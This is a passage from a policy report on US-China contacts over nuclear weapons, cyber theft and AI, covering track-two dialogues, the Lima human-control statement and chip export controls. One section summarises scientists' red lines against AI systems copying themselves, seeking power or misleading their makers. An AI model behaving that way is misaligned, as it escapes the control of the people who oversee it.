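Ending the exchanges also deprived the United States of one of its few views into China's weapons programme. The programme continued to advance, and Chinese weapons scientists went on cooperating with their Russian counterparts. In 2004 a leading Chinese weapons scientist, Hu Side, told Hecker that he supported resuming contact. The general in charge of the programme wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The US official responsible could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and the exchanges between weapons laboratories never resumed.

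Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes did recover. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. The National Academy's arms control talks with a group of Chinese scientists continued after the Cox Report, and Chinese weapons experts still took part. Those talks were unofficial and did not take Chinese visitors into American weapons laboratories, which probably made them easier to defend. In 2008 the two groups published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese, so that each side could be sure what the other meant. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts, which found that several Track 1.5 nuclear dialogues with China had improved each side's understanding of the other but had not produced lasting changes in policy or much reduced mistrust.

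### Crisis lines that worked, and calls that went unanswered

Scientific contacts take years to have an effect, but a crisis line has to work within minutes or hours. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow, and it opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, which gave each side an exact text to translate and time to think before replying.

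Both governments used the link during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, which neither wanted to be drawn into. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent a message saying that the US aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Soviet forces might otherwise have taken them for an American intervention in the war. Nobody can show that a clash would have followed without the message, but the link was meant to prevent this sort of mistake.

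The American record with China is worse. The two presidents gained a direct telephone line in 1998. On 1 April 2001, a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane made an emergency landing on the island. American officials, including the ambassador in Beijing, telephoned their Chinese contacts, who did not answer for hours. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and released them after the United States delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorised landing. A common explanation for the silence is that no Chinese official would speak to the Americans until the leadership had settled on a position, a problem that a better telephone line would not have solved.

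The two countries later added a line between their defence ministries. In 2015 they completed an agreement on crisis communications between their armed forces (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States*, 2015). In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, annual defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, promptly asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two presidents agreed to restore high-level military contacts only in November 2023.

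In these cases China's government withheld contact when it was angry, which was also when the Americans thought contact most necessary. Some Chinese strategists have argued that reliable crisis lines would encourage American forces to operate closer to China by making this less dangerous. If Beijing holds that view, the two sides no longer share an interest in a crisis line, and better equipment or procedures will not make Beijing answer. The AI incident channel that the two governments began to plan in 2026 could fail for the same reason.

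None of the unanswered calls led to a war, however. In 2001 and 2023, the immediate danger had passed by the time the Americans called, because the damaged plane had landed and the balloon was in the sea. These cases show that a channel can exist and go unused, but they don't show how much harm an unanswered call could do if an incident, such as a cyberattack by an AI system, were still spreading.

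### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

For years Chinese hackers had stolen designs and business secrets from American companies. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with doing so, the first such case against employees of a foreign government. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions against those responsible for serious cyberattacks, and by summer news reports suggested he was ready to use them against China. The sanctions would have overshadowed President Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that Beijing responded by sending a senior Communist Party official to negotiate.

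On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. They also agreed to hold high-level meetings twice a year to review how well each side answered the other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. China later made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia.

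Of these cases, the pledge is the closest to a use limit on AI, because it banned hacking for one purpose rather than hacking itself. Both countries could still hack each other for national security. This made many thefts hard to classify, since stolen navigation software can help a company as well as an air force. But outsiders could partly check the pledge, because many of the victims were companies whose networks were monitored by private security firms. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would be harder to check, since a breach would leave no traces outside the other side's command system.

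The best data come from one of those firms, FireEye, whose *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that the company believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were in American networks and the rest in 25 other countries. The number of intrusions active at one time fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that private security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its word.

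However, the decline had begun in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop before Xi's visit, but suggested that China may simply have wanted to avoid bad publicity. The company called the agreement only one point in a series of changes that had been under way for years. FireEye could also see only part of the activity, and an expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* called the sample small. Some of the fall may not have been real, because more skilful hackers would have been harder to detect.

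American pressure fits the timing better than the pledge does, because the decline began soon after the Justice Department charged the army officers. Some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that such pressure worked, according to MIT Technology Review's *The decline in Chinese cyberattacks*. But Xi was also tightening control over the army's hackers and cracking down on officials who used state resources for private gain, and this too had begun before the decline. He did not put the army's cyber units under a single new force until December 2015, which was too late to have started the decline but may have helped to keep the numbers down. The pressure and the reforms overlapped, so it is impossible to tell from the figures how much each contributed. The figures also don't rule out an effect from the pledge, since the hacking might have recovered sooner without it.

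By 2018 the theft had clearly not stopped. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, told reporters in July that the agreement had produced only a "lull", according to Defense One (2018). His office's own report, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018), still put Chinese activity below its level before the pledge. But a founder of the security company CrowdStrike described the trend as accelerating in Johnson (2018), *China backed off from hacking U.S. companies*, and Harvard's Belfer Center cited an American assessment that Chinese cyber espionage had returned to its earlier level.

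Even then, it was not always clear whether China had broken its promise. Most operations that investigators detected against American companies targeted defence contractors, or technology firms whose products support both government and private networks. Beijing could say it had attacked these for reasons of national security, which the pledge allowed. The Strategist, an Australian policy site, reported that China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, appeared to have taken over much of the spying and often exploited such ambiguities.

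Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for the return. One is that Beijing never meant to stop. It had already planned to move the work from the army to more skilful hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and the pledge won it diplomatic credit for a pause that was going to happen anyway. The other is that Beijing kept the promise while it valued good relations with Washington, then lost interest as the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese technology companies. Segal and Laskai note that in 2015 Chinese attacks on American networks fell while attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, rose. This suggests that China's restraint was a concession to the United States rather than a general change of policy, and that Beijing could withdraw it once the relationship soured.

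## The first US-China channels on AI, 2019 to 2024

American and Chinese experts began to discuss AI unofficially around 2018, as tariffs and technology disputes worsened relations between their governments. The governments held their first formal meeting on AI in May 2024 and did not hold a second before President Joe Biden left office. In November 2024, however, the two presidents adopted a principle on nuclear weapons that one of the unofficial groups had published seven months earlier. Members of that group see a connection between their publication and the presidents' agreement.

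### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In July 2019 Tsinghua University invited foreign AI experts to a session at its World Peace Forum. Afterwards the Brookings Institution proposed a regular dialogue to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event, Chris Meserole said he had helped start the dialogue because recent breakthroughs had made AI look militarily important, people in both capitals were talking about an arms race, and the two countries hardly communicated on the subject. He feared this could lead to the kind of spiral that Jervis described.

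The first round took place in Beijing in October 2019, the second in Munich in February 2020 and the third online that October. Two foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, supported the work. The delegations kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when Fu and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, described the results in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020). The delegations had discussed which targets and training data should be off limits, how humans should supervise AI weapons, and what part the two countries should play in writing international rules. Both sides agreed that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and remain under "appropriate human oversight or control". This committed neither side to much, because "appropriate" is vague. The Chinese side proposed sorting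 weapons into five levels of autonomy, which might have made the word more precise. None of the shared points in 2020 concerned nuclear weapons.

Before the early rounds, the delegations exchanged memos on topics including how AI systems fail. Meserole thought the memos on failure had the most effect. An American officer who believes that Chinese engineers don't understand the dangers, and will rush ahead, has an argument for rushing too. A memo showing that Chinese experts do understand the dangers weakens that argument. The race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues supports this reasoning, since each side in it benefits more from precautions when the other is also careful. But scholars and former officials wrote the memos, and what they understand is only indirect evidence of how carefully either army tests its weapons.

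The delegations also worked through imagined crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of these exercises, began with short hypothetical cases, such as an AI-enabled weapon that fires by accident. She later ran games in which Americans and Chinese played on the same team. Her scenarios did not reveal which country had caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own government. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned from the differences what each considered most dangerous. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity, recalled that nobody in the discussions wanted events to get out of control. They agreed partly because Schneider had chosen accidents that neither country would want, and a game about a deliberate attack would have been a harder test of that agreement.

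Much of the group's published work is a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions their governments' agencies had already published and did not try to write joint ones. The results came out that August as what Brookings calls parallel glossaries, one by each team. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on the terms, valued the comparison because it showed where the two sides saw different risks and why. Progress has been slow. For the 12th round, in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Xiao Qian, who helps run the Chinese side, drew encouragement from an earlier glossary of nuclear terms, which took the five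 permanent members of the UN Security Council ten years to complete.

The group's best-known proposal is that humans, not AI systems, must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In April 2024, a few weeks before the first official talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* announced that the two teams had reached a common understanding on this principle. After the two presidents adopted it that November, members of the dialogue suggested in a joint paper how to extend it (Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who led the American delegation, proposed a pledge that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command and communications. The presidents' principle does not cover such interference, since an AI program could blind a country's warning radars while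 humans on both sides kept full control of every launch. Kahl also wanted a shared classification of AI failures, advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, and a way to check that a message sent in a crisis was not an AI forgery.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua raised two difficulties in the same paper. Many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which often makes it impossible to draw a technical line between the two, and a human nominally in control may have no real opportunity to intervene. In a later collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. He preferred identifying the most dangerous steps in a launch decision and asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the presidents' principle.

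By June 2026 the dialogue had held 14 rounds, and its members made fairly modest claims for it. Edelman told Brookings that no track two group could claim better access than an official one, but that it could offer time, because officials cannot spend a hundred hours on one subject or write a fifty-page study of it. Ryan Hass, his colleague in the dialogue, said that some meetings seemed to make no progress and others made a great deal. Xiao had said in January 2025 that the experts had achieved their original aim of understanding and trusting each other, but that tension between the governments had limited their progress and new sanctions made it harder to meet. All these judgements come from people who run or take part in the dialogue. They are good evidence that a few dozen people understand each other better, but much weaker evidence that the dialogue has affected the two armed forces.

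### A simulated accident and the talks in Thailand

The separate group that met in Thailand in May 2024 also uses simulated crises, and one of them changed its agenda. A former senior US official described that simulation anonymously to DefenseScoop. An AI weapon belonging to one of two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. The weapon's owners then try to show that the algorithm was at fault and the attack was unintended. The players soon realised that countries as hostile as the United States and China would not believe this of each other. The owners could prove this only if they had already done a great deal of work to test the weapon and make its workings open to inspection.

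According to the former official, this persuaded the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles, that they needed to go into detail. The group began drafting standards for testing military AI, which the Americans hoped to finish in Thailand. It also worked on what should happen after an accident. Neither country would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so each would need another reason to trust that the other had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. This work is more practical than most of what the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has published, but it would help in a real accident only if both armed forces adopted the standards.

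The group's discussions have also revealed differences that common principles would have hidden. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that a weapon should be 75% safe. When the Americans objected, he asked about the other 25%: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking, but the exchange was tense. The official also assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans. This did not trouble the official, because the Americans wanted their ideas to reach the Chinese government and an intelligence report might reach it faster.

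### Company staff and scientists

Both groups dealt mainly with weapons. Two other channels came closer to the dialogue between AI researchers that Huang later called for. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. The Financial Times revealed the meetings, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* summarised its report. The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates conflicts in regions such as the Middle East, convened the meetings. The organisers had briefed the White House and British and Chinese officials. Participants discussed the risks of AI, spending on safety research, and policy proposals from the UN Security Council and a coming British summit on AI safety.

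One participant argued that international safety standards were impossible unless "this group of actors" agreed on them. But the Chinese experts came from Tsinghua and state-backed institutions, and the large technology companies ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'*. American developers were therefore talking to people who might influence Chinese policy but did not run the companies that would have to apply it. The participants described an exchange of views and reported no agreement.

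The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have produced more definite statements. They bring together senior scientists from China and the West, who first met in October 2023 at Ditchley Park in England. On 10 and 11 March 2024 they met in Beijing, where 24 experts signed a joint statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

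IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named five lines that no AI system should cross. A system should not copy or improve itself without human approval. It should not seek undue power, give substantial help to anyone building weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. It also should not mislead its makers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

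Unlike a use limit, these red lines restrict how AI systems may behave, whatever their owners want. A government that built an autonomous cyber weapon would cross the fourth line on purpose, and the scientists had no way to stop it. They put their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' own account, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but doing so at a private meeting committed them to nothing.

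The scientists' next statement, from Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that they proposed emergency agreements under which national safety authorities would register advanced models and commit to disclosures about them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also called for developers to show their own governments that a system will not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body could later verify that governments were enforcing this, and countries could refuse market access to those that broke the common standards. The group met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 to discuss misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and again called for international cooperation.

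The signatories of these texts had different degrees of access to power. The two most famous Western signatories, Hinton, a retired professor in Toronto, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, were not based in the United States. British officials signed the Beijing statement. The Chinese signatories were better connected. They included Yao and Xue Lan, who were deans at Tsinghua, and Fu Ying, whom Brookings had approached in 2019. None of the signatories could commit an American laboratory or the US or Chinese government to anything.

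According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese experts who were active in international forums on AI safety helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Carnegie also dates Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, before the IDAIS meetings began, so foreign contact probably strengthened a movement that already existed.

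### One official session in Geneva

In November 2023 Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) pointed out that the White House mentioned government talks on the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese statement only listed AI among several subjects for cooperation, such as narcotics control.

An American participant in the Thailand talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been on the summit's agenda without track two, because officials first had to become comfortable with a complicated subject. This may be true of the Chinese government, but it is less convincing for the American one. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), the US had just issued a sweeping executive order on AI and was already pressing other countries to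 accept rules for the military use of AI.

The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before, US officials told reporters that they did not intend to promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research, as Reuters reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt). One added that American technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation", which ruled out any discussion of relaxing the chip controls Washington had imposed since October 2022.

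Afterwards each government published its own summary. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said it had taken "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure", according to Keaten and Chan (2024), *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. Both governments accepted that AI posed risks, but they announced no agreement and held no more formal talks on AI risk for about two years.

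*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported, citing four people who attended the talks, that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames mismatched delegations for what went wrong, saying the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

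That contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the Chinese delegation also included officials from the bodies responsible for science, industry, economic planning and the internet, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). But its leader, Yang Tao, headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*. The delegation may have included people who could discuss technical risks but been led by someone whose job was to manage relations with Washington.

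Hass called the session "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared because the two sides had not agreed on what to discuss. This happened despite five years of unofficial talks and a suggested agenda that the Brookings-Tsinghua group had published only weeks before. The group had recommended starting with military AI and with dangers that threatened both countries, such as cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids.

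Better preparation would have avoided some of the surprise but not the main disagreement, because Beijing most wanted to discuss the chip controls, the one policy Washington refused to negotiate. The session is therefore good evidence that the controls made official talks harder. It does not show that talks would have succeeded without them, since the Chinese delegation also doubted the dangers the Americans had come to discuss.

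### The Lima statement and who prepared it

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control. This was the only limit on AI that both governments put in writing. It appears in almost the same words in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). According to the American text, the leaders also agreed on the need to address the risks of AI, improve its safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese text leaves out these points and instead mentions only cooperation and "AI for good for all".

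The limit covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country can still use AI to detect an attack or advise its leaders. If a faulty AI system reported incoming missiles, a president who believed it and ordered a launch would not have broken the commitment. The statement also includes no way to verify compliance.

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He worried more that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this area, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. By this reasoning, the statement mattered mainly as a basis for later agreements.

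Members of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue have linked the statement to their own work. Kahl told the January 2025 event that the experts had agreed on human control of nuclear launches and were proud the presidents had endorsed it, but he did not say that their work had led to the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the dialogue, said that the presidents' agreement came from the glossary.

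The group published the principle in April 2024 and the glossary in August, so the dates are consistent with some influence. But the glossary is an unlikely cause. Its first six terms concerned weapons, autonomy and how humans work with machines, and the sentence the presidents adopted contains no technical AI term that needed defining.

There is also good evidence that the idea reached the summit through the governments. The United States had already declared that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, and by May 2024 the State Department was pressing China and Russia to say the same. In November 2023, experts had told Breaking Defense that this could become a point of agreement between the United States and China. The Brookings-Tsinghua group may have discussed the idea earlier in private, but the group was not its only source.

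The White House account credits the official dialogue on AI and the two countries' support for each other's UN resolutions for the agreement that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. It doesn't mention unofficial talks, but governments seldom acknowledge them. It is also unclear whether the official dialogue deserves the credit, because the Geneva session is not believed to have covered decisions on nuclear weapons, according to VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*.

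China's behaviour during 2024 suggests that an agreement among experts was not enough. Several months after the Brookings-Tsinghua group announced its agreement, China refused to sign a declaration from a conference in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. A reporter in Lima reminded Sullivan of this recent refusal and asked how China's position had changed. Sullivan said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and that there was one now. In October the Biden administration had issued a memorandum that forbade the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. The memorandum may have made the American position more believable. Beijing may also have preferred a promise made directly to Washington to a declaration by many countries.

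The US government would almost certainly have proposed the principle without the dialogue, so any influence the experts had was more likely to be on the Chinese side. Fu Ying and her colleagues could have assured officials who feared an American trap that the principle was harmless. But no public record shows what the Chinese members told their government. A similar gap in the record makes it hard to judge the influence of the Soviet scientists at Pugwash.

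## Chip controls from 2022 to 2026 and what they changed

BIS had rewritten the chip controls once by the time Chinese officials complained about them in Geneva in May 2024. It has revised them repeatedly since, often because Nvidia had designed a chip that stayed just under the old limits.

### Speed, density and memory, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and machines for making them. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two limits. The first was a speed score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. BIS now calls this score total processing performance (TPP). The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for the links that carry data between chips. Nvidia's A100 met both limits. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit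 operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The controls covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep a chip's speed and slow only its links to other chips. It did this with the H800, a version of its H100 for Chinese customers. The H800 scored 15,832, more than three times the limit on speed, and Nvidia could still sell it legally for about a year. Slower links make it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but good engineers can work around much of the problem, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it trained its V3 model on H800s.

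The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) applied the speed limit on its own and added a limit on performance density, the speed score divided by the area of the silicon. National Law Review explained that BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would equal a restricted one. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 now fell under the strictest controls if its density reached 5.92 points per square millimetre.

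Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a lighter set of controls began. But the rule did not limit memory, and the H20's memory could deliver 4 terabytes of data per second, more than the H100's 3.35. A chip has to read a model's internal numbers from memory repeatedly as the model writes an answer, so memory speed often determines how fast it can answer. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them. Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly weakened versions such as the H20, while Huawei made about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the world's computing power.

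The next rule restricted the memory that Chinese companies could buy for their own AI chips. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips and placing the stack beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024 and required a licence for memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre. It covered Korean memory because the factories use American technology. It did not cover memory already inside a finished AI chip, so Nvidia could continue selling the H20 to China.

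### The H20 and the H200

The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, when the US government stopped sales on security grounds by requiring a licence for it and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July the government promised to grant Nvidia the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Washington's reversal within four months made it hard for anyone in Beijing or in the industry to tell how dangerous Washington thought the chip was.

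The H200 has the same speed score as the H100, almost seven times the H20's, and faster memory than either. The rule that carried out President Trump's decision to allow its sale to China appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January and took effect that day. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a speed score below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or exceed half the number shipped to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

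The easier terms apply only inside China. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so a company could get approval for H200s in Shanghai but expect a refusal for the same chips in Singapore. The rollback of a Biden-era rule had left some doubt about whether subsidiaries abroad needed a licence. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS said they have needed one since November 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

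China did not place the large orders that opponents of the H200 decision had expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, just back from the Shenzhen summit, told CNBC on 20 November that he had seen "a paucity of orders from the Chinese on the H200s", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He gave no figure for the orders, but thought China was trying to build its own chips instead and was "probably many years behind".

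Chinese companies placed few orders, probably because Beijing held them back. The scale of smuggling and renting makes it unlikely that they already had all the chips they needed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported pressure for Chinese suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. If so, Chinese industrial policy had some of the same effect as American export controls in 2026. That would weaken both the prediction that the H200 decision would quickly close the gap and the prediction that sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia.

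### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent access to them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia's best chips and legally let a Chinese customer train models on them.

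BIS filed a rule to restrict this, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", on 16 November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) recorded its publication in the Federal Register on 19 November, and it took effect the same day. BIS still doesn't treat renting as an export, but anyone who ships advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre will supply more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts serving such customers above the threshold.

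Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. That gives them until 17 February 2027. The public can comment until 19 January, and BIS may revise the rule afterwards. Nobody can yet measure the rule's effect, and the estimates of Chinese computing power published in 2026 describe the period before it.

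The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned users, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on. One company under investigation, Singapore-based Megaspeed, rents capacity in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions in that case to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule, as BIS acknowledged when announcing it.

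The rule's purpose, as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to make it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". The rule will probably do less to stop them from running such models. BIS counts linked data centres together, but a company might still be able to rent 700 chips from each of twenty unconnected operators. Those 14,000 chips would be nearly useless for training one large model, which requires fast connections between chips, but adequate for running thousands of copies of a finished model.

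### How much computing power China has

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, mostly because they differ on what to count as Chinese.

Epoch AI has published two recent estimates of China's AI chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* adds up the chips that mainland Chinese customers had bought from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei by the end of 2025. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips have ended up since 2022, whoever owns them. Neither estimate counts a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled and rented chips as well as legal purchases and domestic production.

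An older split of computing power, 75% for the United States and 15% for China, still circulates. The Japanese bank MUFG repeated it in *The AI Weekly* (2026) and credited Epoch. It probably comes from Epoch's list of known large clusters, which covers only 10–20% of the world's total, according to the website *US vs China*.

| Estimate | What it counts | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | Chips that mainland customers bought | Just over 5% |
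| Epoch AI, by location | Chips in China, including Chinese ones | About 10% (US: 72%) |
| ChinaTalk | Chips that Chinese companies buy, make, smuggle or rent | About an eighth |
| MUFG | Older Epoch figures | 15% (US: 75%) |

To add different chips together, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, usually by dividing a chip's speed score by the H100's. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A colleague who had not seen that number then estimated how much computing China's AI services would need and also got about 2.8 million. The match is weak confirmation, because the colleague admitted to a lot of guesswork and acknowledged that both totals could be wrong.

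Smuggled and rented chips could explain most of the gap between the ownership figure and ChinaTalk's total. The ownership figure, just over 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, is about 1 million. If it excludes smuggled chips, Epoch's central estimate for smuggling would add 660,000, and rented chips could account for most of the remaining 1.1 million. The broadest count is the most useful for judging what Chinese developers can do.

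Smuggling is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on indictments and investigative journalism, which point to nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected cases, it gives a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a central estimate that would be about a third of all China's computing power. Trade records offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Errors in customs forms could explain some of the difference, but Epoch AI found the pattern consistent with smuggling. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including the server, the missing $3.2 billion would pay for about 80,000 H100s, so Malaysia would be only one of several routes.

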